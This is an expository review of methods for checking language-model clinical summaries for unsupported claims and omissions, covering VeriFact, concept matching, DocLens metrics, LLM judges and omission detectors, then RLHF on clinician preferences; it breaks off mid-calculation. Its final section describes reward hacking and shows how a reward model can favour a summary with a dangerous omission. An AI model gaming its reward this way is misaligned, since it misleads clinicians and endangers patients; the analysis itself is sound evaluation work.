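A hospital record is often too long to compare in full with every claim, so the checker searches it. VeriFact splits all the patient's notes into facts and stores them in a database. For each claim, it looks for facts that have a similar meaning or share words, and a second model reorders the results by relevance. The model that labels the claim then receives up to 50 facts, with their dates and the type of note they came from.

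The number of retrieved facts affected accuracy more than any other setting the researchers varied, and accuracy was still rising at 50 facts. Searching the patient's whole history worked better than searching only the current admission. Both results suggest that some apparent errors in summaries are search failures. If a clinician recorded a drug allergy four years ago and the search misses that note, a correct claim about the allergy will look unsupported.

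Tests of a checker must also exclude the reference answer from the evidence. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, remove the final discharge summary before indexing a patient's notes, because it contains the hospital course that the model is supposed to write.

Searching the notes cannot correct errors in them. VeriFact treats everything in the notes as true, so if the search returns an old note containing a misdiagnosis, that note can count as support for a false claim even though a doctor later corrected the diagnosis.

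### Labelling each claim

Chung and colleagues label each claim "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". In one of their examples, a model summarized the hospital stay of a 77-year-old man with an infected bile duct. VeriFact split the summary into 30 claims and found support for 27, a claim precision of 90%. The summary attributed his intubation to worsening septic shock, but according to the nursing notes he was intubated for a procedure, so VeriFact labelled that claim "not supported". It labelled the claim that he arrived vomiting "not addressed" because none of the retrieved facts mentioned vomiting.

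A claim that the record contradicts needs a different response from one that the record doesn't address. The reviewer can correct the reason for intubation from the nursing notes. The vomiting may be invented, missed by the search, or something a doctor heard at the bedside and never wrote down, so the reviewer has to look further or ask. A checker that looks only for conflicts would also miss most invented events. *CuraView* reports a test of its detector on 25 discharge summaries by Meditron-7B, an open medical model. The detector flagged 45 of 154 sentences, 38 of them as invented facts. No physician confirmed these flags, so the proportion is only a rough guide.

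VeriFact itself often confuses "not supported" and "not addressed". The remaining claim in the example was that the man had a history of cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle. According to VeriFact's explanation, the evidence didn't mention this, but it labeled the claim "not supported". In one of its best configurations, it labeled no sentences in the model-written summaries "not addressed".

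Researchers also define the labels differently. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026) apply "not supported" to partly supported claims as well as contradicted ones in *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*, the dataset that accompanies the system, so a count of its "not supported" claims is not a count of contradictions. Liu and colleagues use the same dataset but describe the label as explicit conflict. For a record that mentions the fluids and some creatinine values but doesn't establish an improvement, they label the claim "Creatinine improved after fluids" as not addressed. Under the dataset's definition, the claim could count as partly supported and therefore "not supported".

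A low error rate per claim can still mean errors in many summaries. If 1% of claims are unsupported and each summary has 30 claims, about 26% of summaries will contain at least one unsupported claim, assuming the errors occur independently. An evaluation should report both the percentage of claims that are unsupported and the percentage of summaries that contain at least one.

### How well automatic labels agree with clinicians

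The VeriFact dataset covers 100 patients from MIMIC-III. For each patient it has two descriptions of the hospital course, one written by the original clinician and one by Llama 3.1 70B. Each description is split into sentences and, separately, into atomic claims. The current release contains 13,070 of these statements. Three clinicians checked each statement against the patient's notes and labelled it, and the majority label was kept. Where all three disagreed, two more clinicians labelled the statement, and a third helped to settle any remaining disagreement. The first round took 25 clinicians 1,618 hours, so hospitals would like to automate the work.

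The agreement figures below come from the 2025 paper, which used a slightly larger version of the dataset.

| Comparison | Atomic claims | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written text: clinicians with one another | 88.5% | 84.7% |
| Model-written text: VeriFact with the final clinician label | 88.8% | 92.7% |
| Clinician-written text: clinicians with one another | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Clinician-written text: VeriFact with the final label, after merging "not supported" and "not addressed" | 79.2% | 78.5% |

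Chung and colleagues conclude that VeriFact may check facts better than the average clinician, citing 92.7% agreement against 88.5%. HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026) gives 93.2% for the version later published in *NEJM AI*. But the comparison uses VeriFact's result on sentences and the clinicians' result on atomic claims, and on atomic claims the two are almost equal. The study also compared clinicians with one another but VeriFact with a majority vote. A majority vote removes some individual mistakes, so a single clinician would probably agree with it more often than with a colleague.

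High agreement is also easy to reach when most claims are supported. In the bile duct example, a verifier that labelled every claim "supported" would have agreed with VeriFact on 90% of them and found no errors. Clinicians also struggle to agree on the rarer labels. Among atomic claims in model-written text that at least one clinician had marked "not supported", agreement was 34%. Selecting claims this way lowers the figure, but clinicians still disagreed about many of the "errors".

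Liu and colleagues tested error-finding more directly, using a smaller verifier that they had trained on the dataset. Even among its more confident "not supported" flags, about 29% were correct, and these flags caught about 18% of the claims that clinicians had labeled "not supported". Flagging claims at random would have been right about 8% of the time. The verifier is therefore useful for comparing groups of summaries, but a doctor who followed up each flag would usually find nothing wrong. Developers also use such verifiers as training signals.

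VeriFact may also perform worse once clinicians edit a draft. They add things they know from the bedside, and VeriFact's verdicts match clinicians' less often on text that contains such information. A hospital that checks both drafts and signed documents will probably get more false alarms on the signed ones.

### Detectors that match medical concepts

Another kind of detector uses less computation by comparing medical terms instead of whole claims. It can use a tool such as MedCAT, which finds medical terms in a text and links each to an entry in a standard vocabulary, so that "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as the same concept. The detector then flags any concept that appears in the summary but not in the source.

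Hegselmann and colleagues tested this on 100 doctor-written and 100 model-written patient summaries in which two medical experts had marked the errors.

| Detector | Correct flags, doctor-written | Errors found, doctor-written | Correct flags, model-written | Errors found, model-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCAT | 7.4% | 16.4% | 3.4% | 20.3% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 20.0% | 20.8% | 13.0% | 21.5% |

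On the model-written summaries, about 28 of every 29 MedCAT flags were false alarms, and the detector missed four of every five errors. Some of the false alarms probably occurred because the summaries used everyday language and the experts had allowed general medical advice that wasn't in the source, which a concept matcher would flag. A version that also accepted terms with similar meanings did only slightly better.

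Concept matching misses these errors because it checks only whether the same concepts appear in both texts. In one example, a patient with diabetes was taking metformin according to the source, and the model's output included an unsupported instruction to increase it to 1,000 mg twice a day. A matcher would not flag this because metformin appears in both texts. The same model's output also described the patient's pneumonia as "mild", which the source did not. Matching also can't detect a dropped negation, since "fever" and "no fever" contain the same concept. It could catch a wholly new item, such as an operation that never took place, but claim checking is also needed for doses, dates, negation and cause.

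### What DocLens means by precision and recall

Many papers on clinical notes report claim precision and recall as defined in *DocLens* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Both measures use entailment. A text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is true.

claim precision = summary claims that the reference entails ÷ all summary claims

claim recall = reference claims that the summary entails ÷ all reference claims

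The reference here is a note that a person wrote, not the source record. Xie and colleagues assume that the reference contains only important information, so they use precision to measure conciseness. A true but trivial detail lowers precision, but so would a correctly reported lung nodule if the clinician who wrote the reference forgot to mention it.

DocLens checks the summary against the source separately. The model must cite lines of the consultation after each statement, and "citation recall" is the share of statements that the cited lines fully support. The evaluator answers only yes or no, so a statement that the cited lines contradict gets the same mark as one they don't address.

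*Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues, 2025) keeps the DocLens formulas but replaces the reference note with facts from the consultation transcript. Its precision score therefore measures faithfulness, while the original measures resemblance to a good note. Papers may call both "DocLens precision", so readers have to check what the summary was compared with. Recall measures omissions, which also requires deciding which source facts matter.

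### How much inference to allow

How a claim is labeled depends on how far it may go beyond the words of the source. *Beyond Literal Summarization* used a language model to judge claims both with and without medical inference allowed. Allowing it cut the measured error rate by about three quarters, to a figure close to the human annotators'.

The developers' strict judge flagged anything that nobody had directly stated. It rejected "nausea without emesis" because the patient had said "vomiting", and lisinopril because the patient had used the brand name Zestril. The lenient judge looked up terms in medical vocabularies and accepted reasonable inferences. For one patient, it accepted the peptic ulcer inferred from stomach pain and a plan to avoid penicillin-based treatment, since the patient had reported a penicillin allergy. Both judges rejected an invented family history of bowel cancer.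 The developers warn that if evaluators penalize sound inference, models may learn to leave out reasoning that the next doctor needs.

They are right about the synonyms, but few people would dispute that. VeriFact also accepts statements that don't appear word for word in the record. The lenient judge changed the treatment of synonyms and inferences at the same time, so it's unclear how much of the drop in the error rate came from treating inferences differently. Similar averages also don't prove that the lenient judge and the human annotators flagged the same claims.

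The paper's sample note shows why some strictness is necessary. The patient said he had smoked for about fifteen years, and the note records a "15 pack-year history". A pack-year means one pack a day for a year, and he never said how much he smoked. At half a pack a day the figure would be 7.5, and at two packs it would be 30. Doctors use pack-years to help decide who should have lung cancer screening. The note also lists "Peptic ulcer disease" without "likely" or "possible", although the doctor had only ordered tests, so the next reader could mistake a suspicion for a diagnosis. The lenient judge accepted "Consider GI referral if symptoms persist" as standard care, though nobody in the consultation had mentioned a referral.

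In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial products that draft visit notes. They used a language model to find possible errors in the 565 resulting notes, then had the same model and one from another developer try to refute each important one. A third model settled disagreements. The reviewing models could dismiss an error if the note's wording was a defensible inference. Even so, 31.3% of the notes contained at least one confirmed error. Excluding invented identities and dates, which access to a patient record might have prevented, the figure was 24.8%.

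Some of these errors turned the patient's history into examination findings. In one telephone consultation, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note had a physical examination section that described the rash. The patient's description may well have been accurate, but a later doctor will assume that a clinician saw the rash. Another note recorded an ECG as done when someone still had to arrange it. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a doctor to withhold aspirin during a heart attack.

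Fox and colleagues also found that the error rate depends largely on the rule for confirming an error. They gave one model the same 1,295 possible errors twice. It confirmed 9.3% when told to reject any error it could reasonably refute, and 79.0% when asked whether a reasonable reviewer would want a correction before the note entered the record. Two clinicians, working separately, judged all 13 rejected errors they saw to be genuine. The 13 came from errors the reviewing models had rated important, and the clinicians accepted nearly everything they saw, so the result doesn't settle which rule is right.

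The strict and lenient rules are closer than their error rates suggest, because both require a source for every drug, dose and test. A sensible policy would accept synonyms and paraphrases but require explicit evidence for examination findings, completed tests, allergies, doses and plans. An inferred diagnosis could have its own label and pass only if the summary presents it as an inference. Annotators for *Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization* labeled inferences separately, although they still counted them as errors. With separate labels, a hospital can use the same review to calculate the error rate with or without counting inferences as errors.

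### Scoring the two summaries

The record supports all nine claims in Summary A and twelve of the thirteen in Summary B. A verifier should label the remaining claim, "repeat CT in 3 months", as not addressed, because the record contains no plan for it to contradict.

| Rule for plans | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| The record must contain the plan | 9 of 9 (100%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |
| A plan that fits a guideline counts as supported | 9 of 9 (100%) | 13 of 13 (100%) |

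Under the first rule, Summary A has higher claim precision than Summary B, even though it leaves out the nodule and the decision to stop apixaban. Under the lenient rule the two summaries tie, but only because the rule accepts a plan that nobody made. No rule about inference can put Summary B ahead, because Summary A already has the highest possible score. A summary consisting only of "Admitted with pneumonia" would also score 100%.

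A better verifier wouldn't change this result. It would search the record for evidence of each of Summary A's nine claims, find it, and stop. None of those claims concerns the nodule or apixaban, so it would not search for either.

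## Finding what a summary leaves out

An omission leaves no sentence in the summary to inspect, so a checker has to start from the record and know which facts to look for. A good summary leaves out most of the record, so someone must decide what the reader needed before calling a missing fact an omission.

*Dont ignore omissions!* (Reiter, 2026) contrasts summaries with translations. A checker can count anything missing from a translation as an error, because a translation should carry over everything in the source. A summary should carry over only what serves its purpose, and judging that takes knowledge of medicine and of the reader. Reiter thinks this difficulty probably helps to explain why researchers have neglected omissions. A quick search of the papers from ACL 2025, a large conference on language technology, found 96 that mentioned hallucination and none that mentioned omission.

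### Listing the facts and looking for them

A checker usually lists the facts in the source record as short, separate statements, grades each one by importance, and tests whether the summary contains it. The list should come from the record alone, because someone who has already read the summary may pick the facts it mentions.

Testing whether a summary includes a source fact reverses the usual claim check, with the fact treated as the claim and the summary as the evidence. The summary is short enough to read in full, so the checker doesn't need to search it. Partial matches are harder to judge. *MED-OMIT* (Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient who had felt dizzy and light-headed, but whose summary mentioned only the light-headedness. Two of the three doctors who checked it marked the fact as missing, and the third marked it as partly included.

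The results give the summary's coverage, which most papers call recall:

recall = relevant source facts in the summary ÷ all relevant source facts

Summary A, which omits the lung nodule, the apixaban stop and one minor fact, contains 9 of the 12 relevant facts, so its recall is 75%. This figure counts the nodule and the minor fact equally. A weighted version doesn't:

weighted recall = weight of the facts in the summary ÷ weight of all relevant source facts

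Suppose each critical fact has a weight of 3 and every other fact a weight of 1. The record contains 4 critical facts and 8 others, so the total weight is 4 × 3 + 8 × 1 = 20. Summary A omits two critical facts and one other, with a combined weight of 3 + 3 + 1 = 7, so it retains 13 of 20, or 65%.

| | Summary A | Summary B | A summary missing three minor facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 9 of 12 (75%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 9 of 12 (75%) |
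| Weighted recall | 13 of 20 (65%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 17 of 20 (85%) |
| Critical facts missing | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Summary B scores higher than Summary A on both measures, but not on claim precision. The weights are arbitrary, though, and if critical facts had a weight of 10, Summary A would score 56%. An evaluation should therefore also list the missing critical facts, because a doctor can't act on a score of 65% without knowing that the lung nodule is missing.

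### Deciding which facts matter

Some detectors don't use grading. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) describes one called EmbedKDECheck, which turns pieces of the record and the summary into points, placed so that pieces with similar meanings lie close together. It then uses kernel density estimation to measure how crowded each area is with points. If a piece of the record lies where the summary has few or no points, the summary probably doesn't cover it. The method takes little computing power but doesn't measure clinical importance, so it could flag a routine oxygen reading as readily as a lung nodule.

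MED-OMIT, a method from the company Curai Health, grades a fact by its effect on a diagnosis. Schumacher and colleagues designed it for the subjective part of a visit note, which doctors use to draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the patient's symptoms. A language model carries out each step:

1. It lists the facts in the consultation transcript and marks those that are wholly or partly missing from the note.
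2. It draws up a differential diagnosis of up to ten conditions from the transcript.
3. It grades each fact as critical, important or other, according to how much the differential diagnosis depends on it. These grades are worth 1, 0.5 and 0.1 points.
4. It takes the facts that support or count against each condition and groups those that point to the same underlying mechanism. A fact in a group of *n* facts gets a uniqueness score of 1/*n*.

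The penalty for an omitted fact is its importance grade or its highest uniqueness score, whichever is larger. The note's total penalty is the sum over all omitted facts:

penalty = Σ max(importance, uniqueness)

The uniqueness score gives more weight to facts that look trivial but are the only evidence for a condition. Fever, headache and chills all suggest inflammation, so each scores 1/3, and a doctor who reads only two of them can still draw the right conclusion. Omitting a patient's love of iceberg lettuce would normally deduct 0.1 points, but if that detail is the only clue to a *Listeria* infection, which people can catch from contaminated food, it scores 1.

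Schumacher and colleagues had three doctors check 330 facts from 60 consultations. The doctors agreed with 80% of MED-OMIT's decisions about whether a fact was missing and with 89.3% of its importance grades. They saw some of the model's answers before giving their own, which tends to raise agreement. The researchers also compared MED-OMIT's penalties with ROUGE and BERTScore, the two similarity scores described in the previous section. For notes by GPT-4, neither score correlated significantly with the penalty, so a high score did not indicate that a note was complete.

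A differential diagnosis is a less useful guide to what belongs in a discharge summary. The patient in the invented case has pneumonia, and neither the nodule nor the decision to stop apixaban would change that diagnosis much, but the next doctor still needs to know about both.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, instead grade a fact by what would happen if the note got it wrong or left it out. Under their rubric, a fact is critical if the error could plausibly lead a competent doctor to act differently, or if it would remove a safeguard such as an allergy warning. A fact is supporting if the error would only make the note a weaker record, and peripheral if it would have no plausible clinical consequence. Graders who can't decide between two grades choose the lower one. The nodule and the apixaban stop are both critical under this rubric.

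Without a rubric, even closely related models disagree about how important a detail is. Two generations of one model family gave the same grade to 66% of 171 details, but they would have agreed on about 59% by chance, so Cohen's kappa was 0.177. With the rubric, two models from different families reached a kappa of 0.662 on 683 details. The rubric doesn't account for the whole difference, because the graders and the details also changed. In a closer comparison, which kept the original matching of details, kappa with the rubric was between 0.50 and 0.56. A clinician from outside the study graded 12 findings without seeing the existing grades, and gave 9 the same grade and the other 3 a grade one step away.

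The rubric also made the models stricter. One of them graded 64% of a set of details as critical with the rubric, while the same model family had graded 51% as critical without it. Any count of "critical omissions" therefore depends on the rubric used.

### Clinicians' notes as an answer key

An evaluator could avoid grading by treating a clinician's note as the list of facts that matter, as DocLens does. Fox and colleagues tested this approach by comparing clinicians' reference notes with transcripts of the same consultations. They used PriMock57, a public collection in which British clinicians talk to actors playing patients, and ACI-Bench, a public collection of simulated American consultations.

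| | PriMock57 | ACI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Notes audited | 53 | 45 |
| Notes with at least one material discrepancy | 53 | 45 |
| Material discrepancies per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| Missing facts, as a share of all discrepancies | 56% | 51% |

A material discrepancy is one that could change how a reader understands or manages the patient. Some notes stated a suspicion as fact. One clinician said "i think you've got a little contusion", and the note recorded a definite diagnosis.

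The finding that every note had a material discrepancy partly reflects the strictness of the audit. A language model carried it out, and the PriMock57 notes are short by design, so the clinicians probably left out many of the missing facts on purpose. But the rubric graded 345 of the 1,030 PriMock57 discrepancies as critical, and even if half of those grades are too severe, the average note would still have three critical problems. These notes are unsafe to use as an answer key, because a model isn't penalized for leaving out a nodule that the clinician also left out.

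### Asking a judge whether anything is missing

Many developers check notes with an LLM judge, a language model that reads the source and the note and reports problems. To test whether judges notice omissions, Fox and colleagues needed notes where they knew exactly what was missing.

The researchers used a model to list the facts in each transcript, had other model calls check the lists, and corrected the clinicians' notes to match. On consultations the researchers had written themselves, this method found 646 of the 650 facts they had listed, not counting three consultations whose lists had failed the checks. They then made 500 pairs of notes, each with a corrected note and a copy containing one error. The copy omits a fact in 298 pairs and contains an added or altered statement in the other 202. The main tests used 495 of the pairs, from 112 consultations.

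The eight judge designs cover every combination of three choices. The first is whether the judge checks only that the transcript supports the note, or also checks that nothing important is missing. The second is whether it gives a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10. The third is whether the researchers run it once, or run it eight times and combine the results.

The researchers scored each design in two ways. The paired score is the share of pairs in which the judge rates the flawed note below its corrected version, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. In practice, a hospital has only one note and no corrected version to compare it with, so the researchers also measured how often each judge flagged notes with an omission and how often it flagged corrected ones.

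| Judge design | Paired score, added or altered content | Paired score, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Corrected notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes/no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only, yes/no, asked eight times | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only, score, asked once | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only, score, asked eight times | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
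| Support and completeness, yes/no, asked once | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness, yes/no, asked eight times | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness, score, asked once | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness, score, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

All eight designs detected added or altered content well, scoring between 0.79 and 0.94, but they scored only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The best design flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the corrected ones, a difference too small to be useful. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study of drafted patient messages that suggests physicians may not share this imbalance.

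The lead author lists an address at Composo, a company that builds evaluation tools, and the study recommends a method the researchers designed themselves. The researchers have released the pairs of notes, the prompts and the judges' answers, so others can check the results. All the notes come from consultations rather than hospital records.

### Remedies that failed

The table includes three attempted remedies. Telling the judge to check for completeness made it flag more notes with omissions, but also more corrected notes. Switching from yes/no answers to scores made it flag fewer of both. Asking the judge eight times helped slightly when it could compare two versions of a note, but not enough to make it useful on a single note.

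Fox and colleagues also reworded the prompt for a judge that their company uses in production. The prompt included the line "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line reduced detection from 16.4% to 13.1%. Adding an instruction to report omissions raised detection to 25.6%, but the judge still flagged 12.1% of corrected notes, and its paired score for omissions was only 0.556.

Next they used GEPA, a program that runs a prompt on examples, has a language model read descriptions of the mistakes, and rewrites the prompt. One rewritten prompt improved the paired score by 5.2 percentage points on the 20 consultations used to select it, but scored 2.3 points lower than the original on the 47 consultations held out for the final test.

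These failures probably occur because the question "is anything missing?" doesn't point the judge to any particular text to compare. Fox and colleagues cite *AbsenceBench*, a study of non-medical texts in which models were also much worse at detecting deletions than insertions, even when given both the original and edited versions. The models did better when researchers put a marker wherever they had removed text. A hospital can't add such markers without already knowing what is missing.

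The results in the table come from one family of models, which were not allowed to reason before answering. A judge from the Gemini family showed the same imbalance, but with one design it detected about 20% of notes with omissions while flagging at most 3.6% of corrected notes. A stronger or better-equipped judge can therefore do somewhat better with the same question.

### Checking one fact at a time

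Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. Fox and colleagues compared several versions on the 131 omission pairs in their final test set:

| What the judge does | Paired score, omissions |
|---|---|
| Gives the whole note one score | 0.570 |
| The same, with a list of the facts in its prompt | 0.634 |
| The same, with a large reasoning allowance but no list | 0.670 |
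| The same, with both the list and the reasoning allowance | 0.699 |
| Labels each listed fact as present or absent | 0.786 |

Adding the list to the prompt accounts for about a third of the improvement from 0.570 to 0.786. The rest comes from requiring a separate answer for each fact. More reasoning also helps but doesn't replace those separate answers.

The researchers turned this approach into two detectors. The first is a pipeline of separate model calls. One call lists the facts from the transcript without access to the note, and another removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest with the rubric. The pipeline then checks the note for each remaining fact, about 38 per note, and flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

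The second detector is a single prompt that GEPA wrote during an earlier search. It tells the judge to list the facts and check them one by one, but during the search the judge had no room to carry out those steps. With a large reasoning allowance, the judge scored nearly all the corrected notes 10 out of 10, so the researchers could flag any note that scored lower. They ran the detector three times and used the majority result.

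| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with an omission flagged | 72 of 293 (24.6%) | 108 of 293 (36.9%) |
| Notes with a critical omission flagged | 60 of 151 (39.7%) | 89 of 151 (58.9%) |
| Corrected notes flagged | 3 of 112 (2.7%) | 7 of 112 (6.2%) |
| What the reviewer receives | The missing fact, its grade and a quotation | A score below 10 |
| Reported cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 |

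The false-alarm rates are based on only three and seven notes, so the true rates could be two or three times as high, or well below these figures. The choice between the detectors also depends on how long each flag takes to check. A reviewer can check "clindamycin allergy missing" in seconds, but has to read the whole note against the transcript to check a score of 9.

The pipeline does much better when it acts on individual facts than when it averages them. In the final test set, corrected notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%. The difference is small because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a cut-off on this average caught 7.6% of the notes with omissions, while the rule about critical facts caught 20.6%. Plain recall has the same weakness when a developer uses it to decide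 which summaries need attention.

Users of either detector still need to check for false claims. The pipeline's average score detected added or altered content poorly (0.661 on the paired test), because an invented sentence doesn't remove any of the listed facts. The single prompt detected such content well, scoring 0.978.

The researchers built the test the same way the pipeline works, by listing facts from transcripts, and this may be why the pipeline does well. They respond that a separate fact-listing method, with its own prompts and a different model for extracting facts, scored 0.801 on the same pairs. A physician author, who didn't know which method had given which verdict, also judged ten notes on which the pipeline and the best of the eight judge designs disagreed, and sided with the pipeline every time. This evidence makes it unlikely that the result depends on particular prompts,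 but Fox and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether independent clinicians would regard the removed facts as failures of documentation.

### What the rates mean for a hospital

Suppose a hospital drafts 1,000 notes and 300 of them have an omission. At the benchmark rates, the single prompt would catch 36.9% of the 300, or about 111, and miss 189. It would also wrongly flag 6.2% of the other 700, or about 43.

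| | Pipeline | Single prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions caught | 74 | 111 |
| Omissions missed | 226 | 189 |
| False alarms | 19 | 43 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 80% | 72% |
| Share of unflagged notes that have an omission | 25% | 22% |

Most flags would be worth a reviewer's time, but the lack of a flag is only weak evidence that a note has no omission. Overall, 30% of the notes had an omission, and among the notes that the single prompt didn't flag, 22% would still have one. A hospital that reviewed only flagged notes would miss most of the omissions.

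These figures also depend on how common omissions are. If only 100 of the 1,000 notes had an omission, the single prompt would catch about 37 of them and raise about 56 false alarms, so most of its flags would be wrong.

The benchmark rates don't hold for real products either. Fox and colleagues ran both detectors on 261 notes from their companion audit of three commercial products. The single prompt flagged 85.1% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 44.2% of those the audit had cleared. The pipeline flagged 51.7% and 22.4%. Some of the apparent false alarms may be omissions that the audit missed, but real notes also leave out more facts than the benchmark's corrected notes. After the researchers reset the cut-off on these notes, the single prompt flagged 32.2% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 5.2% of the cleared ones. A hospital would therefore have to set the cut-off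 using its own notes, including some that clinicians have already checked.

### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Clinical notes repeat information. In the benchmark's corrected notes, 32% of the facts that the researchers mapped appeared in more than one place. This made it hard to remove a fact completely, and 44% of the researchers' attempts to do so failed a later check, often because the fact was still there in some form.

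The researchers included 57 pairs in which they removed a fact from its main place but left a full restatement elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of these notes. The single prompt flagged four of them, compared with 80 of the 150 notes that were missing a fact entirely.

It is debatable whether these detectors failed, since the information is still in the note. In the wider set of 61 such pairs, 37 kept the fact in the assessment or plan, where a careful reader would find it. But in 55 of the 61, the surviving mention was under a different heading from the removed mention. For example, a discharge summary might mention in its account of the stay that the hospital stopped apixaban, but omit this from its list of medication changes. A general practitioner who updates prescriptions from that list could still renew the drug.

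Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately. For a discharge summary, the checker could require that drug changes appear in the medication list and unexplained findings in the follow-up section, even if the summary mentions them elsewhere. This would need a documentation guideline that specifies where each kind of fact belongs.

### Hospital records

Listing every fact is practical for a short consultation, but a hospital stay produces far more text. Using a language model to grade each sentence makes long records expensive to check. Some systems, such as CARE, grade each sentence this way for every summary.

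OmitEHR avoids that cost by learning what is important from past discharge summaries. Lin and colleagues took 5,000 internal medicine admissions at an academic medical center. A language model labelled each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes by whether the clinician's own account of the hospital course reflected it. The researchers then trained a much smaller model to predict these labels. For a new admission, the small model ranks all the sentences, and a language model checks whether the draft summary covers the top 100. OmitEHR reports any that the draft doesn't cover as possible omissions, at a cost of $0.03 to $0.13 per summary.

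Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked possible omissions for each of 25 model-written summaries. They also reviewed the top ten for each summary from a second system, which uses a language model to grade every sentence. The clinicians did not know which system had produced which candidate.

| | OmitEHR | Language model grades every sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates reviewed | 250 | 250 |
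| Confirmed by at least one clinician | 141 (56.4%) | 83 (33.2%) |
| Confirmed by both clinicians | 71 (28.4%) | 17 (6.8%) |
| Summaries with an omission that both confirmed | 24 of 25 | 12 of 25 |

OmitEHR gave the reviewers more useful candidates, although the two clinicians both confirmed only about half of the candidates that at least one of them confirmed. A language model wrote a short explanation for each candidate, which may have made the candidate look more important. The researchers included no sentences that the summary already covered, so nobody knows how often the clinicians would have confirmed an omission that wasn't there.

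The study also doesn't measure how many omissions OmitEHR missed. To find out, clinicians would have had to read whole records, at about 580 sentences per admission. The system checks only the top 100 sentences, which on average included about 52% of those labelled as reflected in the clinician's account. Many of these labels mark background details, so the 52% doesn't measure how many of the important facts the system finds.

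OmitEHR learns clinicians' habits, as a summarizer trained on their text does, so it may give a low rank to a nodule found by chance. A hospital could reduce this risk by checking certain kinds of fact, such as stopped drugs, allergies and findings that need follow-up, whatever their rank.

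## Training on clinicians' preferences and edits

Besides checking a model's summaries for errors, developers can train the model to make fewer of them. Supervised fine-tuning is a limited way to do this because it shows the model summaries that clinicians wrote but no examples of bad ones. A clinician who compares two drafts, or corrects one, provides both a better and a worse version for training.

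Researchers developed most of these methods on everyday text. A widely used collection from 2020 contains 92,842 training comparisons between summaries, nearly all of Reddit posts, according to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026). Clinical collections are much smaller because only trained clinicians can make the comparisons, and each comparison takes time. Jhaveri and colleagues note that expert preferences are especially scarce for long medical texts.

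### From comparisons to a reward

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *PrivMedChat* (2026), which applies it to medical conversations, sets out its main stages. For a clinical summarizer, they work like this:

1. The developer fine-tunes a model on clinicians' summaries. This is the starting model.
2. The model writes two or more summaries of each record. They differ because the model chooses each token partly at random.
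3. Clinicians compare the summaries and mark the better one, which gives a preference pair.
4. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to give each summary a number, with higher numbers for the summaries that clinicians preferred.
5. The summarizer writes new summaries, the reward model scores them, and training adjusts the summarizer to earn higher scores without moving too far from the starting model.

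The reward model rests on a formula that links rewards to preferences:

P(A beats B) = σ(*r*(*x*, A) − *r*(*x*, B)), where σ(*z*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *x* is the source record, *r*(*x*, A) is the reward for summary A of that record, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, each summary wins half the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, A wins 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, A wins 95% of the time. To fit the reward model, the developer minimizes this loss over all the pairs:

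L = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻))

The preferred summary is *y*⁺ and the rejected one is *y*⁻. The loss is small when the preferred summary has a much higher reward.

In the last stage, training looks for the summarizer with the highest average value of

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y* | *x*) ÷ π₀(*y* | *x*)]

The average runs over the records and the summaries *y* that the model writes for them. π(*y* | *x*) is the probability the model in training assigns to summary *y*, and π₀(*y* | *x*) is the probability the starting model assigned to it. β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Developers often use the proximal policy optimization (PPO) algorithm for this stage.

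The penalty is there because the reward model only approximates the clinicians' preferences. Without the penalty, the summarizer could learn to write text that scores highly for reasons no clinician would endorse, a problem known as reward hacking.

### What a 60% preference does to the model

Suppose clinicians compare Summaries A and B without the hospital record. Summary A is shorter, and nothing in it suggests that a lung nodule and a stopped blood thinner are missing. If 60% of the clinicians prefer it, the formula gives

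*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) ≈ 0.41

The reward model has fitted the clinicians' choices correctly, and it now gives a higher reward to the summary with the dangerous omission. The difference looks small, but training can amplify it. If A and B were the only possible summaries, the best solution to the RLHF objective would be

π(A) ÷ π(B) = [π₀(A) ÷ π₀(B)] × e^((*r*(A) − *r*(B)) ÷ β)

If the starting model writes each of them half the time, the result depends heavily on β:

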